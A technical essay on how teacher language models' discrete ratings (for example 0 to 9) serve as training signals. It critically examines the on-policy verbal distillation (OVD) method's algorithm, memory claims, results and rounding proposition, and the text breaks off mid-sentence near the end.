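# Teacher models' discrete ratings as training signals: scale resolution, reliability and accuracy

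## What a rating is and how training uses it

Large language models now do much of the grading in the training of other language models. A developer asks a teacher model to score a student model's output on a short numerical scale, then uses the score to decide what the student learns from. These scores are easy to collect, and any model that can write text can supply them. But they are coarse, since a scale from 0 to 9 has only ten levels, and they contain errors unrelated to the length of the scale.

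*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of language models as graders. One of its questions asks for the total cost of five science-fiction novels at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. A model answers $295, but the correct total is $280. A second model, the judge, receives the question, the answer and a grading prompt. Under the study's prompt for single answers, the judge must consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, give a brief explanation, and then rate the answer from 1 to 10. The judge might write its explanation and end with "7".

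### From probabilities to a digit

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a digit. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At the place where the rating belongs, a well-prompted judge puts nearly all the probability on the levels of the scale. Say it gives 6 a probability of 0.20, 7 a probability of 0.45, 8 a probability of 0.30 and 9 a probability of 0.05. Under greedy decoding the software takes the most probable token and the reply is 7. Under sampling it draws a token at random in these proportions, and the same judge writes 8 three times in ten.

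Either way, a developer who keeps only the digit discards the other probabilities. For another answer, the judge might assign probabilities of 0.15, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.05 to ratings of 5, 6, 7 and 8. Greedy decoding again returns 7, but the expected score, which averages the levels weighted by their probabilities, is 7.2 for the first answer and 6.4 for the second.

Taking the most probable digit as the rating often produces ties. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges rate pairs of answers from 1 to 9 where the better answer was already known. The most probable digit was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as judge, and in 35% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Within those tied pairs, the expected scores had an accuracy of 72% and 69%, so the discarded probabilities held useful information. The judges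 in that comparison gave the number without explaining first. When GPT-4o explained itself first, the spread of its probabilities (their standard deviation, as a fraction of the scale) shrank from 0.103 to 0.039, because the explanation had mostly determined the verdict before it wrote the digit.

Some training methods use the probabilities the judge gives to its possible answers, not just the answer it outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge must say whether a solution is correct by answering Yes or No, and the reward comes from the logits of those two tokens.

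### Teacher, student and distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or judgements of another, the teacher, which is usually larger or more capable. A teacher that gives ratings acts as a judge.

The most detailed kind of distillation does without ratings. In on-policy distillation the student writes its own answer, and at every position training compares the student's probabilities for the next token with the teacher's. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward*, give the usual measure of the gap, the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

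D = Σ S(w) · log( S(w) / T(w) ),

where S(w) and T(w) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to token w. It is zero when the two agree and grows when the student favours tokens that the teacher thinks unlikely. The signal is dense: as *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, it covers every possible next token at every position the student reaches, including tokens the student never wrote.

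Training a student on the teacher's full distribution over a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens takes 152 million probabilities for a 1,000-token answer. One rating from 0 to 9 carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. On-policy verbal distillation, which Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) introduced in *OVD*, deliberately replaces the probabilities with ratings. This lets the developer use a teacher that has a different vocabulary or sits behind a commercial interface that reveals no probabilities.

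The first model verdicts used for training were comparisons, not scores. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a language model's. The model read two replies and a written principle, and its probabilities for options (A) and (B) became the targets for training a preference model, which then supplied the reward. Those probabilities worked much better as targets than hard labels of 0 and 1, at least when the model answered without reasoning first. With reasoning, the probabilities were almost 0 or 1, and the developers got their best results by clamping them to between 40% and 60%. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade finished chat assistants from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. Developers have since used such scores in training, both to filter data and to reward answers. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical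 report on a family of open models, describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of automatic checks and judges' scores. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), judges give 0 or 1 on tasks with a checkable answer and 0 to 10 on other tasks, to capture finer differences in quality.

### Four uses of a rating

**Keeping items above a threshold.** The developer sets a lowest acceptable rating and drops everything below it. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model for phones, applies this method to a corpus too big for a judge to read. A judge rated a sample of the documents for educational quality, and a regression model trained to predict those ratings from the text scored the rest. The developers kept documents that scored 2 or more and tried rewriting those between 1.5 and 2 to improve their quality.

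A developer can also fix the share of documents to keep and let that share determine the cut-off score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) studies this rule by keeping a fraction k of documents, ranked by a classifier that scores how closely each one resembles a high-quality set. Keeping a smaller fraction gave better results on downstream tasks. Because the classifier's scores are continuous, k can be any percentage. Whole-number ratings produce ties, which make some shares impossible to select by rating alone. If the top 120 of 1,000 documents are rated 9 and the next 300 are rated 8, a developer who wants the best 200 can't use the ratings to decide which 80 of the documents rated 8 to keep.

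**Picking the best of several answers.** The student answers the same question N times, and the highest-rated answer can be added to a training set or given to the user. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that used judges both for training and to improve answers at the time of use. The values of the ratings matter here only in determining which answer comes top.

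**Serving as a reward.** In reinforcement learning the student produces answers, each answer earns a number, and training makes high-earning answers more likely. The common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to one question and scores each against the rest of the group. The group-relative advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation plus a tiny constant:

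A = (R − mean) / (standard deviation + ε).

The constant ε prevents division by zero. Xiong and colleagues include it in the formula, while Lin and colleagues omit it. Every token in an answer gets the same A. Training then raises the probability of each token if A is positive and lowers it if A is negative, in proportion to A.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make a small gap in ratings count as much as a large one. Suppose a judge rates four answers 7, 7, 7 and 8. The mean is 7.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the last answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 9 give the same advantages, apart from the effect of ε. The one-level gap therefore affects the student as strongly as the eight-level gap, even though it may be only random variation in the judge's ratings. If all four answers get a 7, every advantage is zero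 and the group provides no training signal, which is why Olmo 3's developers remove such groups from training.

### Three meanings of true quality

Researchers cannot measure the quality of an answer directly, so they check ratings against one of three proxies. A rating that does well against one proxy can do badly against another.

Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on pairs of answers to MT-Bench questions. On the first turn, GPT-4's single-answer ratings favoured the same answer as a human expert in 85% of cases where neither called a tie, while two experts agreed in 81%. With ties counted, the figures fall to 60% and 63%. Measured against human consensus, GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person.

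Verified correctness means that an answer passes a check, such as matching a known solution or passing test programs. GPT-4 did much worse as a judge of this. When it compared answers to ten maths questions, each in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials. In the question about Benjamin's books, it added $100, $90 and $90, got $295 and accepted the wrong answer it was shown, though it got $280 when it solved the problem alone. When GPT-4 wrote its own solution first and graded against that, the failures fell to 3 in 20. These were comparisons, not ratings, but a judge that misses a mistake also has no basis for lowering a rating because of it.

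The last stand-in is whether a student model gets better at something by learning from the item. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares GPT-4o's ratings of code samples, from 1 to 5 for educational value, with an estimate of each sample's influence on the model under training. GPT-4o rated up to 90% of the samples 1 or 2, and the estimated influence hardly differed from one rating to the next. The ratings therefore did not pick out the samples that helped, though they may have been sensible judgments of educational value.

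The three can differ because they depend on different things. People's judgments depend on clarity and tone as well as content, a checker's result depends only on what it checks, and the effect of an example depends on the student, which gains little from a flawless solution to a problem it can already solve. Zheng and colleagues' training runs provide an example. GPT-4 rated the base model LLaMA-7B 2.74 out of 10. Training on 3,000 selected conversations raised that rating to 5.95, while the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on a far larger set of conversations produced nearly the same rating, 6.00, but an MMLU score of 47.1.

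Ratings that agree less with stronger models can also produce better students. Zhang and colleagues compared judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 with judges that answered true or false. With the more capable of their two judges, the ratings agreed less often than the true-or-false answers with the majority verdict of three stronger models, yet students trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. A claim that ratings are accurate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers used as a stand-in for the truth.

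### Four parts of a rating

Whichever stand-in one picks, the same accounting applies:

rating = true quality + bias + random error + rounding error.

A reading from a bathroom scale has the same four components. True quality corresponds to the person's actual weight. Bias is error that repeats in the same direction, as when the scale reads a kilogram heavy every morning, or only when it is on carpet. Random error is the variation between readings when the same person steps on three times in a row. Rounding error arises because the display shows only whole kilograms.

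Suppose an answer deserves a 6.2. The judge model tends to rate long answers too high, which adds 0.6 to this one, and this particular call happens to come out another 0.5 too high. The total is 7.3, which is not on the scale, so rounding takes off 0.3 and the rating is 7. A reader who sees only the 7 cannot recover these components. The sum is a way of accounting for the rating, and the model need not compute 7.3 anywhere. It also requires true quality to be in the same units as the rating, so an influence estimate or a pass/fail result has to be converted before it can be subtracted from the rating.

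Repeating a rating separates random error from bias. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the same answer and criterion five times and counted how often the verdicts agreed. Perfect agreement would rule out random error but not bias. Greedy decoding, for instance, makes a judge's replies almost identical, so any error in one reply recurs in the others and becomes bias.

Experimenters can test for bias by changing something that should not affect the rating. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the answers, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the numerical scale. When they converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the score on a 0-to-5 scale. Rounding may explain some of these differences, since whole numbers on a 0-to-5 scale are 20 points apart after conversion, but 5.7% of the scores differed by more than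 20 points, which is hard to explain by rounding alone.

Different uses of a rating tolerate different errors. If a judge adds a point to every rating, more items pass a fixed threshold, but selecting the top share, picking the best of several answers and computing the group-relative advantage all give the same results, provided the scale's maximum does not cap the raised ratings. If the judge adds a point only to long answers, the error can distort all four uses.

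## Distillation with scores from 0 to 9

In on-policy verbal distillation (OVD), the teacher rates each of the student's attempts at a problem from 0 to 9 during training, and one of the teacher's own solutions replaces any attempt rated below a threshold. Xiong and colleagues proposed the method in January 2026 as an alternative to token-level distillation. They argue that it needs far less memory, works with teachers that reveal no probabilities and trains better students. The memory argument depends on a comparison with the form of token-level distillation that uses the most memory, and the ratings contribute less to the best results than the method's name suggests.

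### The algorithm

At the start of each training iteration, the student generates N trajectories for every problem in a batch (N = 8 in the mathematics runs). In mathematics, a trajectory is a chain of reasoning steps that ends in an answer. For questions that need a web search, it also contains the student's queries and the retrieved documents.

The teacher then gives each trajectory y a rating S(y). The software samples this rating from the teacher's probabilities for the levels. A threshold θ settles what happens next:

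keep y if S(y) ≥ θ; otherwise replace y with a trajectory written by the teacher.

Every trajectory in the resulting group, whether from the student or the teacher, receives a reward for matching a reference answer. In mathematics the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For web questions it is the word overlap F1, which is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two answers. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the student answers "Curie", the reward is 2 × 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.67. The rewards determine each trajectory's group-relative advantage, which is used to adjust the student's probabilities, with limits on how far any single update can move them.

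OVD uses the rating only to decide whether to keep a trajectory, not to calculate the reward. With θ at 7, correct answers rated 7 and 9 have the same effect on the student, so OVD reduces the ten levels to a yes-or-no decision.

The printed algorithm narrows the rating's role further, because it replaces a trajectory if the rating is below θ *or the answer is incorrect*. Suppose the student writes eight answers to a mathematics problem, of which five are wrong and three are correct, with the correct ones rated 9, 7 and 5. With θ at 7, the teacher replaces the correct answer rated 5 and all five wrong answers, which it would replace whatever their ratings. Ratings therefore matter only among correct answers, where they could filter out those reached by bad reasoning. For web questions the rule is unclear, since Xiong and colleagues don't say how much word overlap makes an answer correct.

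In mathematics, this extra condition means that every student answer that survives is correct and earns 1. If the teacher's replacements are also correct, all eight rewards equal 1, so the group provides a training signal only when the teacher makes a mistake. The paper's equations describe a different rule, in which the rating alone decides whether an answer stays. Under that rule, a wrong answer rated 8 stays in the group with a reward of 0, and training can push the student away from it. The two rules would train the student quite differently, and Xiong and colleagues don't say which one produced their results.

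One equation in the paper allows each reasoning step its own reward, although the only reward the paper defines depends on the final answer. One of the proofs uses an acceptance probability that rises gradually with the rating, while the algorithm uses a sharp cutoff.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that their training gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient for a mixture of accepted student trajectories and teacher trajectories. This does not mean that the ratings are unbiased, and the theorem would hold even if the teacher always overrated long answers. They further prove that the student approaches the teacher's performance, assuming that the teacher comes to accept nearly all the student's trajectories and that the accepted ones become as good as the teacher's own. A teacher that gave everything a 9 would meet the first condition immediately, however weak the student was. The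 second condition assumes that high ratings go to good trajectories.

### The memory argument

To show what it costs to match the teacher's probabilities over the full vocabulary, Xiong and colleagues consider a batch of 8 problems with 4 trajectories each, 8,192 tokens per trajectory and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. Storing one 32-bit number (4 bytes) for every possible token at each position takes

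8 × 4 × 8,192 × 152,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 159 GB.

They round this to 160 GB. Their formula also counts a 16-bit copy of the same numbers, which raises the total to about 239 GB. Their own runs used shorter outputs, of at most 3,072 tokens in mathematics and 500 in web search.

With ratings, the teacher supplies at most v numbers for each of the K reasoning steps in a trajectory, where v is the number of levels. Xiong and colleagues estimate that this shrinks the teacher's signal by a factor of roughly N·V/v, where N is the number of trajectories and V is the vocabulary size. They give the example of a 48,000-fold reduction for N = 32, V = 152,000 and v = 10, but these values give 486,400, about ten times as much. The formula is also wrong, because both methods store data for all N trajectories. N therefore cancels, and the ratio is L·V/(K·v), where L is the length in tokens. For a trajectory of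 8,192 tokens in 50 steps, the reduction would be about 2.5 million-fold. This is larger than the paper claims, but the exact ratio hardly matters, because the ratings take up almost no space on any of these figures. The student must still compute its own probabilities over the whole vocabulary to train, and OVD does not reduce that computation.

The choice of comparison matters more than the arithmetic. Most on-policy distillation doesn't store the full vocabulary. In the sampled-token variant, the teacher supplies one probability per position, for the token w that the student actually wrote, and that token's reward is

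log T(w) − log S(w),

where T(w) and S(w) are the teacher's and student's probabilities. The reward is positive when the teacher thinks the token more likely than the student does. For the batch above, the teacher's signal takes about 1 MB instead of 159 GB. Lin and colleagues call this the most widely adopted variant, and Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, likewise describe it as the most common. As *OPRD* (2026) sets out, its memory use grows with the batch size and the length of the output but not with the vocabulary.

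Top-k distillation keeps only the k most probable tokens at each position. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) reports that the teacher's top 16 tokens hold most of the probability and take up 144 MiB per batch.

Both shortcuts lose information. A sampled-token update is right on average, but it depends heavily on which token the student draws. In an example from *Look Before You Select* (2026), the full-vocabulary update made "union" and "sum" less likely and "overlap" and "intersection" more likely. The sampled-token update wrongly promoted "sum", and the top-k update did not directly correct "overlap" or "intersection". *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) rejected the sampled-token variant because its noisy gradients often made training unstable. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), by contrast, found no clear benefit from the full distribution. That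 comparison used tokens sampled from the teacher and measured how much of the gain from worked examples in the prompt a student could retain after training without them. The student retained 84.2% with sampled tokens and 82.0% with full distributions.

Engineers have also greatly reduced the storage and memory that the full-vocabulary method needs. DeepSeek's developers used it with more than ten teachers. They stored each teacher's final internal state for each token, which is far smaller than the list of logits, and recomputed the logits during training. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes software that computes the exact divergence by processing the vocabulary in slices and keeping only running totals. The selective method in *Look Before You Select* cut peak memory in the backward pass, the stage that computes the gradients, by 70.5% at a length of about 8,000 tokens. It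 matched or beat full-vocabulary training in all six settings tested.

Saving memory is therefore a weak reason to prefer ratings. A stronger reason is that ratings don't require access to the teacher's probabilities, whereas even the sampled-token variant needs the teacher's probability for the student's token. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) groups OVD with methods for teachers whose internals are unavailable. However, *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) notes that querying the teacher repeatedly throughout training takes substantial computation. Rating every step separately multiplies the queries, and the teacher must also write its own solution after each rejection.

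### Results on web questions

For web questions, Xiong and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter students. The teacher, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate a search engine, answered the students' queries and rated their trajectories. The best student, built on Qwen-2.5-3B, averaged 43.96% exact matches across eight question sets. The closest baseline, ZeroSearch, which also trains a student with a simulated search engine, averaged 31.07%. Search-R1, which can use a real search engine, averaged 29.69%.

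The student's 12.9-point lead over ZeroSearch includes help from the teacher, which also rated the student's work at test time and intervened when the rating fell below 10. Xiong and colleagues describe this as intervention in nearly all cases. Without this help, the same student averaged 40.97%, a lead of 9.9 points.

Even that figure is poor evidence for the ratings, because the training threshold was also 10. The highest possible rating is 9, so the teacher replaces all of the student's trajectories and the ratings have no influence. Xiong and colleagues describe this setting as full replacement. The student then learns only from the teacher's work, which is hardly on-policy. With a training threshold of 5, where ratings can make a difference, the average without help at test time was 37.51%, still 6.4 points above ZeroSearch.

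The averages for all the threshold combinations, in per cent, are:

| Student | Teacher | Training threshold | Test threshold 0 (no help) | Test threshold 5 | Test threshold 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7B | 5 | 37.51 | 39.04 | 41.94 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 7B | 10 | 40.97 | 42.79 | 43.96 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 14B | 10 | 38.41 | 39.59 | 41.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7B | 5 | 35.19 | 37.01 | 37.04 |
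| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7B | 10 | 30.58 | 34.06 | 31.01 |

In Xiong and colleagues' table, a test threshold of 5 beat 0 in all five rows, but 10 beat 5 in four of them. They write, however, that 5 consistently beat both. The last row, the only one where 5 beat 10, is doubtful because the eight scores printed for its test threshold of 10 average 31.26 and seem to be in the wrong columns.

The best training threshold depended on the student. Without help at test time, full replacement raised the Qwen student's average by 3.5 points compared with a threshold of 5, but lowered the LLaMA student's by 4.6 points, to the same level as Search-R1 (30.52%). The larger teacher produced worse results than the smaller one at all three test thresholds.

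Xiong and colleagues also compared ways of reading the rating at test time. For the Qwen student with both thresholds at 5, drawing the rating at random from the teacher's probabilities raised the average from 39.04% to 41.09%, which they present as a benefit of sampling. Their table appears to contain three more such comparisons. With a training threshold of 10, the Qwen student's average fell from 42.79% to 22.82%, a drop they don't discuss. The LLaMA student's averages changed by half a point or less.

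Xiong and colleagues also compared their trained teacher with one guided only by a prompt. On the seven sets other than GAIA, the hardest, the best average was 48.6% with the trained teacher and 24.1% with the prompted one. They conclude that learning to imitate a search engine taught the teacher to judge trajectories. But the teacher supplied both the search results and the ratings, so better search results alone could explain the gap.

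### Results in mathematics

The mathematics runs trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one or two problems, repeated for hundreds of steps. The teacher was QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. In one of the problems, a lock has a three-digit code, and each digit comes from a set of five. Someone finds the code on the last possible attempt, and the student model must work out how many attempts came before it. The answer is 5³ − 1 = 124.

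After 800 steps on a single problem, the student's average over ten tests had risen from 29.6% to 55.3%. This is the 25.7-point gain that Xiong and colleagues report in their abstract, though elsewhere they give the starting point as 23.9%. Most of the gain doesn't come from the ratings. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a single problem, with a reward for correct answers and no teacher, reached 52.7%, so OVD added 2.6 points. The lead also changed hands during training:

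| Training steps | Reinforcement learning, one problem | OVD, one problem | Reinforcement learning, two problems | OVD, two problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45.8 | 45.1 | 52.2 | 55.2 |
| 500 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 55.1 | 54.1 |
| 600 | 47.9 | 51.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 |
| 800 | 52.7 | 55.3 | 54.7 | 56.7 |

OVD was ahead in four of the eight comparisons, and its average over all eight was 0.7 points higher. Xiong and colleagues write that it consistently outperformed reinforcement learning on one problem, but it did so only at 600 and 800 steps.

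The 2.6-point lead is also fragile. The average gives every test the same weight, and about four fifths of the lead comes from three small tests, SAT-Math, Gaokao and AIME 2024. The increments between their scores suggest that they have about 32, 14 and 30 questions. If so, OVD answered two more questions correctly on SAT-Math, one more on Gaokao and two more on AIME. On the other seven tests, its average lead was 0.8 points. A second training run could easily reverse a five-question difference, and the paper reports only one run per setting.

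These results also make it doubtful that the runs followed the printed algorithm. A capable teacher should usually solve the lock problem, so nearly every group would contain only correct answers and provide no training signal. But the student improved a great deal.

### The scale and the missing comparisons

Xiong and colleagues describe a scale from 0 to 9 throughout the main text, but the prompt in their appendix uses a scale from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 for incorrect or irrelevant steps, 4 to 6 for partially correct ones, 7 to 9 for correct and well-reasoned ones and 10 for an optimal step. The difference affects what the thresholds mean. A threshold of 10 would accept trajectories that the teacher considered optimal on the scale from 1 to 10, but would accept none on the scale from 0 to 9. The number 10 may also take two tokens, and software that read only the first would then record a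 1.

The prompt has the teacher rate one reasoning step at a time, but the algorithm requires a rating for the whole trajectory, and the paper gives no rule for combining the step ratings. The prompt also instructs the teacher to output only a number, although Xiong and colleagues present explanations of mistakes as an advantage of verbal feedback.

Every OVD experiment used ten levels, so none tested the paper's proposition that more levels approximate quality more closely, or its warning that a teacher may be unable to use 100 levels consistently. OVD acts only on whether a rating clears the threshold, so a natural test would be to ask the teacher to accept or reject each trajectory. If that worked as well, the other levels would be useful only for adjusting the threshold.

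They also did not compare the accuracy of OVD with that of token-level distillation, the method it is meant to replace. Their baselines were prompting methods, search-trained models and reinforcement learning. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, came closer to such a comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B with GPT-5.2 as teacher and included OVD as a baseline, but used its ratings as rewards rather than to decide which trajectories to replace. This version of OVD raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 24.17% to 61.56%. Accuracy reached a similar 62.50% when the teacher gave each answer an overall score, and 65.02% when it checked each answer against a list of specific criteria.

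Hong and colleagues used a different teacher, Qwen3-30B-A3B, for their token-level runs because GPT-5.2's probabilities aren't available. With this teacher, the two token-level methods reached 47.92% and 50.66%, while the list of criteria reached 63.33%, so feedback in words can beat token probabilities. They did not run OVD with Qwen, so OVD's 61.56% can't be compared directly with the token-level results.

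Hong and colleagues also tested how well each signal separated correct from incorrect answers to AIME problems. Scores based on the criteria ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, while the teacher's average log-probability for the answer's tokens did so only 35% of the time, worse than chance. They suggest that a teacher can assign a higher probability to fluent but flawed reasoning than to a correct solution in an unfamiliar style. Token-level training uses the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities, so the 35% figure does not directly measure its training signal.

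## What rounding to a few levels loses

OVD's experiments all used ten levels, but the paper also makes a theoretical case for using more. Suppose a trajectory has a true quality Q between 0 and 1, and the teacher reports it as a whole number S from 0 to v − 1. Dividing S by v − 1 returns it to the scale from 0 to 1. Proposition 3.4 limits the average gap between the two:

mean of |Q − S/(v − 1)| ≤ 1 / (2(v − 1)).

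The limit on rounding error is 1/18 (about 0.056) for ten levels and about 0.005 for 100. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a longer scale makes trajectory selection more precise.

That conclusion needs several premises. Each trajectory must have a single true quality Q, and the teacher must know Q and report it as floor((v − 1)Q), where floor means rounding down to a whole number. The values of Q must be spread evenly between adjacent levels. Good selection must also depend on how numerically close a rating is to Q, which the paper takes for granted.

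### What the teacher knows and reports

Xiong and colleagues mention the teacher's internal value function, an estimate of how good an attempt is, as one possible source of Q. OVD neither trains such a function nor reads one from the teacher. If Q does come from the teacher, it is only the teacher's estimate, and the proposition limits only the error added by rounding that estimate to a digit. Suppose the teacher's estimate for a wrong proof is 0.90. It reports an 8, which stands for 8/9, or 0.889. The rounding error is only 0.011, but the rating is still far too high for a wrong proof.

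If a mathematics answer's score depends only on verified correctness, the score is either 0 or 1, and two levels record it exactly. More levels could help only if quality has intermediate values.

The teacher doesn't follow a fixed rounding rule either. OVD samples the rating, whereas floor((v − 1)Q) always gives the same number for the same trajectory. The prompt also doesn't specify that ratings should be equally spaced in quality. It doesn't explain how a 7 differs from an 8, and the gap between a 3 and a 4, where a step stops being incorrect, may be much larger than the gap between a 1 and a 2.

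### Rounding down and rounding to the nearest level

Even a teacher that knew Q and followed the rule would not always meet the stated limit, which is 0.056 for a ten-level scale. For example, if a trajectory has a quality of 0.77, multiplying by 9 gives 6.93, which rounds down to 6, and 6/9 is 0.667. The gap is 0.103, nearly twice the limit. In the worst case, Q is just below a step and the gap approaches 1/(v − 1), or 0.111.

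Rounding down never raises a score, so it biases ratings downward, by half a level on average if quality is evenly spread. The top rating is almost unreachable, because a trajectory gets a 9 only if Q is exactly 1. With two levels, a teacher that followed this rule would reject every trajectory with Q below 1.

The proof first establishes the safe limit of 1/(v − 1), then halves it by assuming that Q falls evenly within each step. The average gap is exactly 1/(2(v − 1)) under that assumption, but it can be larger for other distributions. For example, it would be 0.103 if every trajectory had a quality of 0.77.

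Xiong and colleagues add the condition that Q has a bounded density, meaning that its values don't pile up without limit at any point, but this isn't enough. For example, if Q always falls in the top tenth of a step and is evenly spread there, its density is never more than ten times that of an even spread, yet the average gap is 0.106.

The proof cites Gray and Neuhoff's (1998) survey, *Quantization*, for the even spread of errors. Quantization replaces continuous values with a limited set of levels, as rounding does. The survey explains that rounding errors behave like evenly spread noise only under certain conditions, including small steps and a smooth distribution. Those conditions may not hold here, because ten levels are not many and a student's attempts at one problem may cluster around a few levels of quality.

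The proposition holds if quality is rounded to the nearest level. With ten levels, a quality of 0.77 then becomes a 7, which stands for 0.778, and the gap falls to 0.008. No gap can exceed half a step, or 1/(2(v − 1)), whatever the distribution of quality. If quality is evenly spread, the average gap is half that limit, 1/(4(v − 1)), or 0.028 for ten levels. The standard equal-step scheme that Gray and Neuhoff describe already places the boundaries midway between levels. A developer with rounded-down ratings can get the same average gap by adding half a step to every rating below the top one.

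### What a threshold needs

Accepting or rejecting a trajectory doesn't require a rating close to Q. With ten levels and rounding down, a rating is at least 7 exactly when Q is at least 7/9, or 0.778. A developer who wants exactly the trajectories at or above that quality can select them without error, even though the ratings are half a level too low on average. Rounding to the nearest level moves the cut-off to 6.5/9, or 0.722, and the selection is still exact.

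Xiong and colleagues argue that more levels bring the decision closer to the ideal one, but this is true only when the ideal cut-off lies between two steps. Suppose quality is evenly spread and a developer wants to keep every trajectory with a quality of at least 0.82. On the ten-level scale, a threshold of 7 also lets in the 4.2% of trajectories between 0.778 and 0.82, while a threshold of 8 wrongly rejects 6.9%. With 100 levels, the nearest cut-off is 81/99, or 0.818, and mistakes fall to 0.2%. This precision is useful only to a developer with a reason to prefer 0.82 to 0.778. Xiong and colleagues chose thresholds such as 5 and 7 without deriving them from a target quality.

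Rounding also removes the order of answers within a level. Qualities of 0.78 and 0.88 both become 7, while 0.89 becomes 8, so a difference of 0.10 disappears while one of 0.01 remains. This lost order matters when choosing the best of several answers, but not when comparing each answer with a fixed threshold.

### How much variation survives

To measure how well ratings distinguish answers, one can ask what share of the variance in quality they retain. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If Q is evenly spread from 0 to 1, its variance is 1/12. Now divide the range into v equal bins. Inside a bin, quality is evenly spread over a width of 1/v, so its variance there is 1/(12v²). The total variance is the variance between the bins' averages plus the average variance inside them. A rating identifies the bin and loses the differences inside it, which gives

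share retained = (1/12 − 1/(12v²)) / (1/12) = 1 − 1/v².

*Least Squares Quantization in PCM* (Lloyd, 1982) derives the same loss of 1/v² for electrical signals converted into a limited number of voltages. Equal bins are also best when the values are evenly spread.

| Levels | Average gap, rounding down | Average gap, rounding to nearest | Variance retained, equal bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.75 |
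| 5 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.028 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.9999 |

Ten levels already retain 99% of the variance, so going to 100 could recover at most the remaining 1%, even if every premise of the proposition held. The proposition is therefore a weaker argument for long scales than the elevenfold reduction in the average gap suggests.

Xiong and colleagues also contrast their average absolute error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/v, with the average squared error of the best unequal steps, which shrinks in proportion to 1/v². These rates are not directly comparable because they describe different kinds of error. Lloyd's result for evenly spread values shows that the average squared error of equal steps also shrinks in proportion to 1/v².

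Quality that clusters around an average loses more with few levels. Cohen (1983), in *The Cost of Dichotomization*, considers researchers who split a measurement with a normal, bell-shaped distribution into high and low. The split multiplies its correlation with any other variable by

e = h / √(p(1 − p)),

where p is the share of cases on one side of the cut and h is the height of the standard bell curve there. At the mean, p is 0.5 and h is 0.399, so e is 0.798. Squaring e gives 0.637, the share of the explained variance that remains. This agrees with Lloyd's calculation, in which the best two-level scale for a normal distribution loses 36.3% of the variance. With four levels the best scale retains 88%, with eight 96.5% and with 16 about 99%.

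The share retained falls as the cut moves away from the mean. It is 0.439 for a cut one standard deviation above the mean, which leaves 16% of cases on the upper side, and 0.269 at one and a half standard deviations. In one of Cohen's examples, a researcher with 80 cases looks for a true correlation of 0.30. Splitting one variable at the mean reduces the chance of detecting it to what it would be with 50 unsplit cases. Cohen separates this loss from random error because it would occur even with perfect measurements. Random error weakens the correlation further.

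OVD's threshold makes the same kind of split, and a strict threshold discards more information than one near the middle. Training that only needs to accept or reject answers can do without the lost information, but a developer who later wanted to rank the accepted answers or give the better ones more weight would need it.

Unequal steps can reduce the loss. Lloyd shows that in the scale with the lowest average squared error, each boundary lies midway between the values that represent the neighbouring levels, and each of those values is the average of the items in its level. For a normal distribution with eight levels, the boundaries fall at the mean and at 0.50, 1.05 and 1.75 standard deviations on either side. The steps are narrowest in the middle, where most items lie. If most answers are good, a rubric could describe several degrees of good work and put all failures in one level. However,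 Lloyd's scale minimises the average error over all items, and a developer who keeps only the top 2% needs fine distinctions in that range, even though few items fall there.

### Levels that a judge rarely gives

All these figures assume that the judge uses every level. Suppose instead that it has ten levels but gives a 7 to the weakest 30% of answers, an 8 to the next 50% and a 9 to the best 20%. The effective number of levels is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

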